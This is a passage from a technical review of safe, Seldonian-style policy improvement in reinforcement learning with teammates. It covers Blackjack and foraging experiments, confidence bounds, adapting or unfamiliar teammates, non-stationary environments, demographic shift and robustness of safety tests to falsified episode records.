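In ordinary blackjack, a player draws cards to get a higher total than the dealer without going over 21. In the version used here, two partners play against the dealer with all the cards visible, and each chooses to hit (draw) or stick. If they choose the same action, the game proceeds as usual. If they disagree, nobody draws, the turn passes and they receive 0.5 points. They receive 5 points if the dealer goes over 21 and nothing if they go over. After ten turns, the values of the hands decide the winner.

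The score increases by 1 for every turn on which the partners agree, so here the reward directly encourages behaviour that the score discourages. Ten turns of disagreement earn a reward of 5, as much as the dealer going over 21. The score also favours long games because it is totalled over the episode. Agreeing on five turns out of ten scores higher than agreeing on all three turns of a short game.

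In this experiment, Zorzi and colleagues trained an agent for a million steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, and saved it at a medium and a high level of training. They made eight policies from these two versions by adding different amounts of random action, then used four as candidates and four as behaviour policies. The teammate followed one of three hand-written rules based on the value of its hand, all of which were on the list of types. The threshold made exactly one of the four candidates acceptable.

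The baseline without a safety test often returned an unacceptable policy. The doubly robust algorithm needed about 5,000 episodes before it began to return policies regularly, and it returned more with Student's t than with Bernstein. With 10,000 episodes, every policy it returned was acceptable. The per-decision variant returned no policy at any data size.

With very small data sets, the t version occasionally returned an unacceptable policy, while the Bernstein version never did. Zorzi and colleagues describe these failures as rare. A failure rate at the 5% limit would produce about four failures in 80 runs, so a few failures do not necessarily mean that the true rate was above the limit. But the t version returned few policies from so little data, and a large share of them may have been unacceptable.

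### Level-Based Foraging

Level-Based Foraging is a standard test for ad hoc teamwork. Players move around a grid collecting food, and each player and each piece of food has a level. Players next to a piece of food can try to load it, and they succeed if their levels add up to at least the level of the food. For example, a level-1 player and a level-2 player must cooperate to load a level-3 item. The experiment had two players and two pieces of food.

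*Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) describes the usual version of the game, in which the players who load a food item share its reward in proportion to their levels. The rewards are scaled so that collecting all the food is worth 1 in total. Zorzi and colleagues instead made the reward equal to the food's level, so their returns are not directly comparable with those from the usual version.

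The experiments used a PPO agent trained for 20 million steps and saved at three points. Adding random actions to the saved versions produced four candidate policies and three behaviour policies. The teammate followed one of three hand-written policies, chosen at random, and the algorithm was given all three as the possible teammate types.

The constraint in this task was a minimum expected return, which is reasonable for someone who wants to know how well a policy will do before switching to it. However, it makes the test easier because the reward and the constraint cannot conflict. If any candidate policy meets the minimum, the one with the highest true return does too.

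With Student's t, the algorithm returned an acceptable policy in about 75% of runs with 10,000 episodes. The Bernstein version did so slightly less often, especially with 5,000 episodes. Neither version returned an unacceptable policy, and the per-decision variant returned no policy at all. The baseline without a safety test returned some unacceptable policies from small data sets, but none from 5,000 or more episodes.

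The baseline became safe at about the point where the doubly robust algorithm started to return policies consistently, much as in the insulin simulation.

The size of the task helps explain why the algorithm needs so much data. If the 31,000 pairs include only the agent's own six actions, there are about 5,200 states and 186,000 combinations of a state and both players' actions. Five thousand episodes contain 125,000 steps, too few to include every combination once, and the algorithm fits its model to only some of those steps.

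### How random the behaviour policy was

The amount of data needed also depended on the behaviour policy, the policy that collected the data. The learned policies in Blackjack and foraging are ε-greedy: they take a random action with probability ε and their preferred action otherwise. When Zorzi and colleagues separated the results by behaviour policy, more random policies gave higher solution rates in both tasks. The solution rate was very low, and sometimes zero, when ε was below 0.3, but rose as high as 100% on the larger data sets when ε was larger. The effect was clearest in Blackjack with the Bernstein bound and less consistent with Student's t.

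Zorzi and colleagues attribute this to exploration, since a more random policy visits more states and tries more actions. More randomness also keeps the importance weights smaller. Suppose a candidate policy in Blackjack sticks 95% of the time in states where the behaviour policy prefers to hit. With ε = 0.1, the behaviour policy sticks only 5% of the time in those states, so each recorded stick has an importance ratio of 19. With ε = 0.4, it sticks 20% of the time and the ratio is 4.75. After three such turns, the cumulative weight is 6,859 with ε = 0.1 and about 107 with ε = 0.4.

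The comparison reuses the runs from the main experiments, so the result for each level of randomness depends on a single behaviour policy. These policies may also have come from different stages of training, which could explain part of the difference. Still, the effect is in the direction that the mathematics predicts.

The results are also averaged over behaviour policies, so they do not show how much the solution rate varied between them. A solution rate of 75% in foraging could mean 100% with two behaviour policies and 25% with the third. An owner usually has data from whatever policy happened to be running, which may not have been very random. Making it more random could be dangerous outside a simulator, because a warehouse robot that takes a random action on 30% of its steps could cause many of the collisions that the owner wants to prevent. The owner could limit the randomness to actions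 known to be safe, but the data could then be used to evaluate only candidates that keep to those actions.

### What zero failures can establish

As in the single-learner experiments, an absence of failures sets an upper limit on the failure rate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives medical researchers a shortcut for samples of more than 30: if none of n patients had an adverse event, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n. It warns against concluding from zero events that a treatment does no harm. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* presents a simple expression that also works at other confidence levels. For independent runs, the exact 95% limit is

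$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The table applies this to the Bernstein version, which had no failures in any task.

| | Allowed failure rate | Upper limit, all runs at one data size | Upper limit, one behaviour policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain World | 15% | 4.9% | 13.9% |
| Blackjack | 5% | 3.7% | 13.9% |
| Level-Based Foraging | 5% | 9.5% | 25.9% |

Chain World is well within its limit, and Blackjack is narrowly within its own. The foraging result is consistent with a failure rate almost twice the allowed one. Confirming a 5% limit takes at least 59 runs without a failure, and foraging had only 30 runs. The last column is more relevant to an owner whose data come from one particular behaviour policy, and in that column only Chain World is within its limit.

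These figures count No Solution Found as a success, which is correct under the Seldonian definition. But a run that returns no policy gives little evidence of whether the safety test can detect a bad one. In Chain World with 20 episodes, the t version returned about 15 policies in 60 runs. If each had a 25% chance of being unacceptable, the baseline's highest rate, the chance that all 15 were acceptable would be only 1.3%. At 10%, the baseline's lowest rate, it would be 21%. The safety test may have removed bad policies in this setting, but 15 policies are too few to be sure.

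The foraging experiment provides even less evidence about the safety test. With 5,000 or more episodes, the baseline had no failures either, so the test had few mistakes to prevent. Blackjack is the best of the three experiments for evaluating the test, because its reward conflicts with its score and three of its four candidates are unacceptable.

Zorzi and colleagues picked the thresholds d by hand, which was reasonable because an experiment needs both acceptable and unacceptable candidates. But how hard it is to reject the unacceptable candidates depends on how far they fall below d, and the paper reports neither the thresholds nor the candidates' true scores. With four candidates and δ = 0.05, each test has a nominal error rate of 1.25%. If the estimates are normally distributed, a candidate just below the threshold passes about 1.25% of the time, and a candidate one standard error below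 it passes only about 0.06% of the time. If the unacceptable candidates were that far below the threshold, even a test with many times its nominal error rate would probably show no failures in 80 runs.

In Blackjack and foraging, Zorzi and colleagues also limited the range of the estimates, which invalidates the guarantee if doing so raised the low estimates. The per-decision variant with the Bernstein bound does not depend on Lemma 1, but it returned no policy in any experiment. The useful results therefore came from versions with weaker theoretical support.

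There is good evidence that the doubly robust estimator needs less data than per-decision importance sampling, but it is less clear how much of this advantage comes from knowing the teammates' types. The doubly robust algorithm has a model of the transitions and a list of types that includes the correct one, while the per-decision variant has neither. A fairer comparison would add a doubly robust estimator that learns from the data how the teammates behave, or treats them as part of the environment. If that estimator did nearly as well, an owner would not have to list the types. Zorzi and colleagues say that knowing the types helps but is not crucial.

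### Limits on scale

They acknowledge that requiring lists of candidates and types can be unrealistic and may burden the user unnecessarily, but they think people often know enough about a task to suggest good candidates. They plan to look for ways to estimate the types from data and to search directly among neural network policies instead of using a list. Such a search would need the split-data design, because the algorithm cannot divide δ among a practically unlimited set of networks.

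The other main obstacle is that the algorithm has to repeat the exact calculation of Q̂ for every candidate and every score. Neural networks and XGBoost failed to replace this calculation. Zorzi and colleagues consider this problem key to real-world use, but they do not say why the approximations failed. Inaccurate values may have made the estimates too variable for any candidate to pass.

The foraging task is small by current standards. A count of just over 31,000 state-action pairs would fit a 6 by 6 grid with the food always in the same places, since 36 × 36 player positions, four combinations of remaining food and six actions make 31,104. *JaxAHT* includes foraging on 7 by 7 and 12 by 12 grids. Two players have 16 times as many possible positions on the 12 by 12 grid as on a 6 by 6 grid. *JaxAHT* also includes the cooking game Overcooked and the card game Hanabi. The full version of Hanabi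 has far too many states for exact calculation. The doubly robust algorithm also requires the agent to observe the full state, but Hanabi players cannot see their own cards.

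## Teammates who are new or who adapt

In all three experiments of Zorzi and colleagues, the teammates followed policies from the list of types and did not change them between the recording and the new policy's use. The only information the algorithm lacked about the teammates was which listed policy each was following. An unlisted type would merely have made the estimates less precise, but the guarantee covers only the recorded teammates.

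In Blackjack, the algorithm needed about 5,000 episodes with a partner before it regularly returned a policy, so the partner was only mildly unfamiliar. Passers-by who help an injured cyclist, by contrast, have never met. Researchers commonly assume that a partner does not change, even when the agent starts with no record of that partner. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) acknowledges that partners may change or adapt, but keeps each partner's policy fixed throughout.

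### A replaced colleague

In the single crossing from before, the robot scores 1 for getting across safely and 0 for waiting or colliding. A candidate that goes 90% of the time averages 0.81 with a conservative colleague, so with enough data it passes a threshold of 0.75. If a reckless robot replaces that colleague, the candidate's average drops to 0.18. The lower bound was correct for the old colleague, and more episodes with that colleague would have made it more precise without showing how the candidate would do with the new one.

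If the owner knows how both colleagues choose their actions, the old record is still useful. The teammates' probabilities no longer cancel, so they have to go into the importance weight:

$$\rho(H) = \prod_{t=0}^{L-1} \frac{\pi_c(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)} \cdot \frac{\tau_{\text{new}}(u_t \mid s_t)}{\tau_{\text{old}}(u_t \mid s_t)}$$

The conservative colleague slows down 90% of the time and the reckless one 20%. Each recorded slowdown therefore gets an extra factor of 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and each failure to slow down gets 0.8/0.1, or 8. The estimate then averages 0.18, the correct value. But a mistake about either colleague's policy would now bias the estimate. The extra factor also multiplies the mean squared weight by about 6.4 per crossing, or by about 120 million over ten crossings.

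For short episodes, the owner could use these weights to test every candidate against every type on the list. This would be closer to Zorzi and colleagues' stated aim of a policy that is reliable whatever the other agents are doing. The owner would not have to divide δ among the types, because a candidate that is unacceptable with one type could be accepted only by passing that type's test by mistake, which happens with probability at most δ/ℓ.

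If the owner does not know the new colleague's policy, the robot needs new data. Nigam (2026), in *Collaborative Decision-Making in Ad Hoc Teams*, reaches a similar conclusion about GPAT, the method that switches between policies from a library. Ensuring an improvement over the library would require evaluating each policy with the new team, which takes many samples. Nigam proposes value estimates that take a description of the teammates' policy as an input. The agent could then work out this description from its first experiences with a new team.

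### A colleague who learns

A teammate who reacts to the robot by a fixed rule causes no problem, even if the rule depends on everything that has happened so far in the episode. Problems arise when the robot's actions change that rule from one episode to the next.

Suppose the behaviour policy goes at half of all crossings and the colleague slows down at 90% of them. They collide when the robot goes and the colleague does not slow down, so collisions happen at 0.5 × 0.1 = 5% of crossings. A more patient candidate policy goes at only 10% of crossings, so the predicted collision rate from the recorded data is 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. But after the owner has used this policy for a few weeks, the colleague has learned that the robot nearly always waits, and slows down only 20% of the time. Collisions now happen at 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% of crossings, which is more than under the less cautious behaviour policy.

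The old data could not have shown this, because the colleague had never worked with such a patient robot. If the colleague was already learning during the recording, the episodes also depend on each other, which violates the usual bounds' assumption of independence.

Researchers in robot motion planning have met the same problem with conformal prediction, a technique that uses a predictor's past errors to set a safety margin around its next prediction. A robot might use the margin to decide how much room to leave a pedestrian. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) describes a "chicken-and-egg" problem in which changing the robot's policy changes how pedestrians behave, and new data on the pedestrians then changes the policy again. It proposes updating the policy repeatedly, using a form of conformal prediction that tolerates some shift in the data.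 Binny (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, uses a similar loop and gives conditions under which it converges. In simulations with two and three agents, the method improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods.

The warehouse owner could borrow this idea by changing the policy in small steps and recording new episodes after each one. Small steps also keep the importance weights small. But each step needs its own safety test, with its own chance of failure, and the process could settle on a useless policy. For example, if the colleague speeds up whenever the robot becomes more patient, the robot may end up never going.

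### When good pairings hide a bad one

Even colleagues who never change can cause trouble if the record mixes several of them. Suppose the robot works with a different colleague each shift, and let its margin with a colleague be its expected score with them minus the threshold. If the margin is +0.2 with 90% of colleagues and −1.0 with the other 10%, the average is

$$0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times (-1.0) = +0.08$$

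With enough data, the candidate passes even though it is far below the threshold with one colleague in ten. The result is statistically correct because the average is above the threshold. This may be fine if a bad shift only means fewer packages, but if the colleagues are people, the same few people bear all the danger.

An owner who can tell the colleagues apart can test the policy with each one separately. This takes longer, because collecting the same number of episodes with a colleague who works one shift in ten takes ten times as many shifts. Separate testing also provides no guarantee for a colleague who joins next month.

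### Counting teammates instead of episodes

A guarantee that covers future teammates needs an assumption about how they resemble past ones. *High Confidence Generalization for Reinforcement Learning* (Kostas, Chandak and colleagues, 2021) assumes that environments come from a fixed distribution. Its algorithms train on some of these environments and give probabilistic guarantees of safety, under several definitions, in others. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) found that agents could behave perfectly in a limited set of training environments and still fail dangerously in new ones from the same distribution.

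Kostas and colleagues write about environments, so applying their approach to teammates is an inference. The link between the two comes from Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, who treat every team as a separate environment. If team σ follows a fixed joint policy τ_σ, its behaviour can go into the transition function:

$$P_\sigma(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_u P(s' \mid s, a, u)\,\tau_\sigma(u \mid s)$$

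A guarantee for environments from a distribution then becomes a guarantee for teams from a distribution.

In the simplest version, the owner fixes a policy, draws n teammates at random and checks whether the policy is safe with each. The earlier arithmetic for runs without a failure applies to teammates too. Since 0.95^59 is just under 5%, if the policy is safe with all 59 independently drawn teammates, the owner can be 95% confident that it is safe with at least 95% of the population. The table gives the number needed for other shares, and for a test that allows one unsafe teammate. The owner has to choose between the two tests beforehand.

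| Share of teammates to confirm as safe | No unsafe teammate | At most one unsafe teammate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

If the owner tests four candidates on the same teammates, dividing δ among them raises the 59 to 86.

For estimating safety with new teammates, 10,000 episodes with one partner are a sample of one. If 10% of the population is unsafe and the data cover three partners drawn at random, there is a 73% chance that all three are safe. Buying 59 robots with identical software also gives a sample of one. If the robot works in teams of four, the owner has to sample whole teams, because two partners who are each safe alone may be dangerous together.

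The figure of 59 also assumes that the owner knows for certain whether each pairing is safe. In practice, each pairing needs its own safety test. If that test wrongly passes an unsafe pairing at most 5% of the time, the number of teammates needed rises only to 62. Wrongly rejecting safe pairings is a bigger problem. If the test rejected a safe pairing 10% of the time, 62 safe pairings would all pass only about 0.15% of the time.

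Suppose the scores lie between 0 and 1 and every pairing's true score is 0.1 above the threshold. With Hoeffding's inequality, about 900 episodes per teammate are enough for a 90% chance that all 62 pairings pass. That is about 56,000 episodes, or more than six years of back-to-back one-hour shifts, even if the candidate controls the robot. Importance weighting would usually require more episodes.

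Recording a single episode with each new teammate takes much less effort. The episodes are then independent draws from the population of teammates, so the ordinary bounds apply to the average over that population. But this average can again be good even when the agent performs badly with some teammates.

These guarantees fail if next year's robots come from a manufacturer that the sample did not include. Even if the population stays the same, a policy that is safe with exactly 95% of teammates has a 64% chance of at least one unsafe pairing among the next 20.

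### Training for the worst teammate

Villin and colleagues do without a known distribution of teammates. They adapt minimax-Bayes reinforcement learning, which Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, had studied for uncertain environments. An opponent called nature chooses the probabilities β of the training teams, and the agent chooses a policy π to maximise its expected return U against nature's worst choice:

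$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\beta}\; U(\pi, \beta)$$

Nature can put all the probability on one team, so good pairings cannot make up for a bad one. A policy that solves this problem has the best possible worst-case return over the training teams, but that return may still be unacceptable. A user could replace the return with a safety score and compare the worst-case score with a threshold, but would need an accurate simulator to calculate that score.

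Nature could also choose a teammate with whom every policy does badly, and the agent would learn nothing. Villin and colleagues therefore offer a second version based on regret, the best return possible with a team minus the agent's return. Every policy has zero regret with such a teammate, so nature gains nothing by choosing it.

The first test of the method was three rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 4 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. The second test was a cooking game in which two players earn 20 points for each soup they deliver. The table compares the worst-case method with training on all teams equally often.

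| | Average, training teams | Worst, training teams | Average, new teams | Worst, new teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, worst-case training | 7.69 | 3.00 | 8.34 | 3.00 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, equal training | 8.54 | 2.00 | 8.07 | 2.48 |
| Cooking, worst-case training | 266.9 | 225.3 | 195.7 | 66.0 |
| Cooking, equal training | 209.7 | 96.8 | 151.4 | 33.6 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns the guaranteed 3 points by always defecting against someone who always defects. Worst-case training gave the agent so little experience of cooperative partners that it never learned to respond to them. Its largest loss was with one training team, where it earned 9 points less than the best possible policy. The regret version reduced the largest loss to 3.79 points, but its worst return was only 2.26.

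In the cooking game, worst-case training did better on every measure, but its lowest score fell from 225 to 66 with new partners. Some of those partners may simply have been harder to work with, since the lowest score was about 225 with a different set of unseen partners from the Melting Pot benchmark. Worst-case training also had the higher average over the training teams, which equal training should maximise, so at least one of the two methods was far from its optimum. The guarantee covers only exact solutions. Villin and colleagues suggest that the changing mix of partners worked as a curriculum and sped up learning.

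They also prove a result for new teams that resemble the training teams. Let ε be a limit on how far a new team's action probabilities differ from those of the closest training team, adding up the differences over actions and teammates in the worst state. The worst-case return then falls by less than

$$\frac{\varepsilon\, T^2 R}{2}$$

where T is the number of steps and R is the largest reward at one step. In the prisoner's dilemma test, ε was 0.5, so the permitted loss was 0.5 × 9 × 5 / 2 = 11.25 points. This is more than the 3 points guaranteed in training, so the theorem promises nothing there, although the worst return did not in fact fall. For a 200-step episode with rewards of at most 1, keeping the loss below 1 would require ε to be below 0.00005.

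The published formula's bound on the loss is also slightly too small if rewards can be negative. Suppose that in a one-step game the reward is 1 if the teammate picks A and −1 if the teammate picks B. If the teammate goes from picking A 60% of the time to picking it half the time, the expected reward falls from 0.2 to 0, a loss of 0.2. The action probabilities change by 0.2 in total, so the formula gives a bound of only about 0.1. Replacing T² with T(T + 1) fixes this. The original formula holds for non-negative rewards, which both experiments used.

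The training teammates may react to anything they have seen during an episode. For example, one of the nine in the prisoner's dilemma copied its partner's last move. But the teammates do not learn from one episode to the next, so the method does not solve the problem of the patient robot and its increasingly reckless colleague.

### Covering every kind of teammate

Worst-case training depends on which teammates are in the training population. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023) proposes a way to choose them. A best response to a teammate is a policy that earns the highest return with that teammate. A coverage set contains at least one best response to every possible teammate, and it is a minimum coverage set if removing any policy would leave some teammate without one.

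In one test game, two agents each walk to a corner of a grid. They earn 10 points if they meet at corner A or B and 8 if they meet at C or D. They earn nothing if one goes to A and the other to B, or one to C and the other to D. Any other combination earns 6. The minimum coverage set has four policies, one for each corner.

Earlier methods trained pairs of policies to do well together and badly with members of other pairs. This made it harder to find all four corners, because an agent heading for C still earns 6 points with a partner heading for A. Rahman and colleagues' algorithm, L-BRDiv, only requires each pair to do slightly better together than either member does with someone from another pair. It adjusts the weight on each requirement during training, much like the Lagrangian methods described earlier. In this game, it was the only method tested that found all four policies.

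Rahman and colleagues then trained agents with the generated teammates and tested them with unseen teammates that followed hand-written rules. L-BRDiv's agents did significantly better than the others in three of four games. In the fourth, a version of the corner game with equal rewards, every method found the full set. In Level-Based Foraging, the full set had six policies, one for each order of collecting the objects, and L-BRDiv found four or five of them.

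An agent that could recognise any teammate and play every policy in the minimum coverage set would earn the highest possible return with anyone. L-BRDiv is not guaranteed to produce such an agent, because it searches for a preset number of policies and has not been proved to find them all. The experiments covered only two-player games and measured robustness by the average return over teammates, which could hide a few bad pairings. The method also has no safety constraint, so in the warehouse the best response to a colleague who usually slows down might be Fast, even if that sometimes causes collisions.

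*ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) alternates between improving the agent and generating teammates that expose its weaknesses. Its agents significantly outperformed the alternatives when paired with unseen teammates in Overcooked and Level-Based Foraging.

These methods could supply both the candidates and the teammate types that Zorzi and colleagues expect the user to list. The Seldonian test would then check the candidates against recorded data. But generated teammates are not a random sample of the teammates the robot will meet, so 59 safe pairings with them would not show that the robot is safe with 95% of real teammates.

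### Human partners

People change their habits, and nobody can write down a person's exact action probabilities. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, trained an agent to infer the location and tendencies of a partner who is often out of view. On three benchmarks, the agent had the highest mean performance of the methods compared, and an evaluation with people in one game also supported the approach. As in most work on unfamiliar partners, the main measure was average performance rather than a limit on harm.

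*Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (2026) includes safety constraints. It accounts for a person having several distinct options, such as passing on the left or the right, and for the choice possibly depending on earlier interactions. A safety filter makes the robot more cautious when the person's behaviour is more uncertain. The method can also recalibrate its predictions while the robot is working, so it does not rely on people behaving as they did in the past.

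That is an advantage over a guarantee based only on old records. However, guarantees from this kind of recalibration usually limit the share of errors over a long period, and the margins widen only after the predictions start to go wrong, so a colleague who suddenly becomes reckless could cause a collision before the robot has adjusted. The warehouse owner could combine the two approaches, using recorded data to reject unsafe policies before they run and a filter to respond to changes afterwards.

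## What happens when the other assumptions fail

A warehouse can become more dangerous even if every colleague keeps driving the same way. Floors wear smooth, batteries weaken and new stock blocks the view at a crossing. The standard bounds assume that old episodes are a fair sample of future ones, that the records are accurate and that the owner has measured the right thing.

### Forecasting a gradual change

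Suppose a policy's average score falls steadily from 0.90 in the first month to 0.81 in the tenth, and the threshold is 0.81. The average over all ten months is 0.855, so with enough data the policy passes the safety test. But if the trend continues, its score next month will be 0.80, below the threshold.

*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) introduces SPIN, a Seldonian-style algorithm that tests a forecast of a policy's performance instead of an average. This requires some limit on how the future can differ from the past, and limiting how much the environment changes is too weak. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the largest possible return is 100. If the transition probabilities after each action shift by a total of 0.001 between episodes, a policy's expected return can still change by up to 9.9 from one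 episode to the next.

They therefore assume that each policy's expected return J follows a smooth curve over time:

$$J(i) = w_1\phi_1(i) + w_2\phi_2(i) + \dots + w_d\phi_d(i)$$

Here i is the episode number, the functions φ are fixed in advance (sine and cosine waves, for example), and the weights w are unknown. Using a single constant function gives the usual assumption that nothing changes.

SPIN uses per-decision importance sampling to estimate how the candidate would have done in each past episode. It fits the curve to these estimates by least squares and extends it to a future episode. To find the margin of error, it uses the wild bootstrap. It takes the gap between each estimate and the curve, flips the gap's sign with probability one half, and adds the gap back to the curve. SPIN then makes a new forecast from this artificial history, and repeats the process many times to measure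 how much the forecast could have varied by chance. Like the insulin algorithm, it then compares the candidate's lower bound with the current policy's upper bound.

One test simulated a recommender system for a user whose interests changed with the seasons. The table shows how often each method broke the safety constraint, which required the new policy to do at least as well as the existing one. The target was 5%.

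| | No change | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Safety test that assumes no change | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Forecasts without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The test that assumes no change did worst when change was slow. Faster change made the estimates vary more, which widened the margins, so the algorithm usually kept the old policy. Slow change didn't widen the margins much but was still enough to make the test's conclusion wrong. An owner therefore can't dismiss the problem just because the warehouse changes only a little each month.

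SPIN also improved on the existing policy by more than the ordinary test did whenever the environment changed. When the environment did not change, SPIN's improvement was smaller, because fitting a trend uses up data. In a second test, on simulated diabetes patients whose insulin sensitivity varied, SPIN's failure rate stayed near 5% even though the true trends did not exactly fit the assumed curve.

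SPIN is still only quasi-Seldonian. The proof for its margins holds only as the number of episodes goes to infinity, and two of the failure rates in the table are above the target. The method also assumes that the robot's own actions do not cause the change, which rules out colleagues who learn from the robot. Because it fits a curve to past data, it can't predict a sudden change such as a sensor breaking.

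### A different mix of the same situations

A candidate's average collision rate can rise when some kinds of shift become more common, even if nothing changes within each kind. Suppose a candidate collides in 0.5% of ordinary shifts and 3% of holiday shifts. If 10% of the recorded shifts were holiday shifts, its average collision rate is 0.75%, which is within the owner's limit of 1%. If the share of holiday shifts rises to 40%, the rate becomes 1.5%, which exceeds the limit.

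*Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem for classifiers, which sort people or things into categories. It assumes that the proportions of groups may change but everything within each group stays the same. If the user knows the new proportions, the paper's method, Shifty, reweights the records to match. In the warehouse, each holiday shift would get a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4 and each ordinary shift a weight of 0.6/0.9 = 0.67. The reweighted average is 1.5%, and the candidate fails.

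Often the user can give only a range, such as 10% to 40% holiday shifts. Shifty then finds the mix within that range that gives the highest upper bound on the undesirable behaviour, and uses that bound in the test. The candidate in this example would fail again, because it is acceptable only if at most 20% of shifts are holiday shifts.

The main experiments in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* used US census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The constraints required fairness between Black and white people, and the proportions of men and women changed after training. Ordinary Seldonian algorithms were fair on the original population but often unfair on the new one. Shifty's failure rate stayed below the 5% limit on both. It needed slightly more data than the ordinary algorithms to return classifiers consistently, but its classifiers were just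 as accurate.

The experiments ran only 25 trials for each amount of data, and even a set with no failures would be consistent with a true failure rate of 11%. They also used new populations that satisfied Shifty's assumptions, so they do not show what happens when the assumptions are wrong. If holiday shifts themselves become more crowded, reweighting the old ones will not help.

More recent work tries to make the predictor itself less sensitive to the proportions of protected groups. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026) defines a predictor as fair if its predictions stay stable when those proportions change. Its guarantees cover a range of proportions, so the user doesn't need to know which one will occur.

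### False records

All of these methods assume that the episodes happened as recorded. In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Ozisik and Thomas asked how much damage false records could do. They considered the worst case, where someone deliberately adds k false episodes to the data, because a test that withstands this will also withstand k accidental errors. Such errors are common enough; one project on treating sepsis, for example, took its training data from doctors' handwritten notes in intensive care.

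Their measure of security applies to a candidate that is truly worse than the current policy. Let J be the current policy's expected return. A safety test is α-secure if, for every possible way of adding k false episodes,

$$\Pr(\text{lower bound from the corrupted data} \ge J + \alpha) < \delta$$

The owner would have to raise the required return by α to keep the original protection, so a smaller α means a more robust test.

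Ozisik and Thomas analysed plain and weighted importance sampling, each with Hoeffding's inequality, and found both fragile. For weighted importance sampling, α can be slightly above 1 in the worst case. Because the returns in their analysis lie between 0 and 1, the false records could then make the worst possible policy look perfect. For plain importance sampling, α is roughly the value for weighted importance sampling multiplied by the largest possible importance weight.

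Ozisik and Thomas then tested both estimators on a small grid task and a diabetes simulation, with 1,500 genuine episodes in each. One false episode was enough for a worse policy to pass the safety test with weighted importance sampling, while it took 49, or about 3% of the data, with plain importance sampling. They warn against concluding that plain importance sampling is less sensitive. Weighted importance sampling estimates performance more accurately, so a small error is enough to change the test's result. They compare the 49 episodes to a morning's data from an insulin pump with the wrong settings.

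Panacea defends against false episodes by capping the importance weights so that no single episode can count for too much. The user chooses α and gives an upper limit on the number of false episodes, and Panacea calculates the cap. In the diabetes simulation with weighted importance sampling, setting α to 0.01 raised the number of false episodes needed from 1 to 65, but setting it to 1 gave no protection.

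A low cap also shrinks the weights of genuine episodes, so good policies are less likely to pass the safety test. The user also has to guess how many records are false. Ozisik and Thomas suggest using known error rates when a standard program processed the data, but a warehouse owner may have no such figure.

### When nobody logged the probabilities

If a person drove the vehicle, the owner has to estimate the behaviour policy's probabilities from the data, and small errors multiply over an episode.

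Suppose the driver went at half of all crossings, but the owner estimates 45%. For a candidate that always goes, the ratio at each crossing is 1/0.45 instead of 1/0.5. Over ten crossings, the cumulative weight is 2.9 times its correct value, so a candidate with a true score of 0.3 gets an average estimate of 0.86. Adding more episodes with the same wrong probability would only make the owner more confident in the wrong answer. *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) gives an upper bound on this bias that grows exponentially with episode length, and an example in which the bias itself grows exponentially.

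In *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018) found that, surprisingly, estimated probabilities often gave a lower average squared error than the true ones, provided that the estimates came from the same episodes as the scores. Suppose the driver's true probability of going is 50%, but by luck they went at 60 of 100 recorded crossings. Every "go" scores 1, and the candidate always goes, so its true score is 1. With the true probability, the estimate is 60 × 2 / 100 = 1.2. With the estimated probability of 60%, it is 1, because the error in the probability cancels the luck in the data.

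Zhou, Hanna and colleagues explain the effect in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (2025). For a single decision, using observed frequencies in this way turns importance sampling into a doubly robust estimator. Over longer tasks, letting the estimated probabilities depend on more of the episode's history lowers the variance further in large samples but adds bias in small ones. The doubly robust estimator gains less, and if its model is accurate, using more history adds bias without reducing the large-sample variance.

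The lower average error isn't enough to make a safety test reliable, because the test's bounds assume unbiased, independent estimates, and here every estimate depends on probabilities calculated from all the episodes together. Chandak and colleagues warn that estimated probabilities may lead to more safety violations.

The method used to estimate the probabilities also matters. Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, found that neural networks could give badly wrong probabilities on real medical data. A simpler method, based on the most similar recorded cases, gave better probabilities and better estimates of how well new policies would perform.

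Baseline bootstrapping, which copies the old policy where data are scarce, can keep a guarantee without knowing that policy. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, replace the old policy's probabilities with the observed frequencies. The failure limit rises from δ to δ + 2δ′, where the user chooses δ′, and the permitted loss increases by

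$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|S||A| + 4\ln(1/\delta')}{2N}}$$

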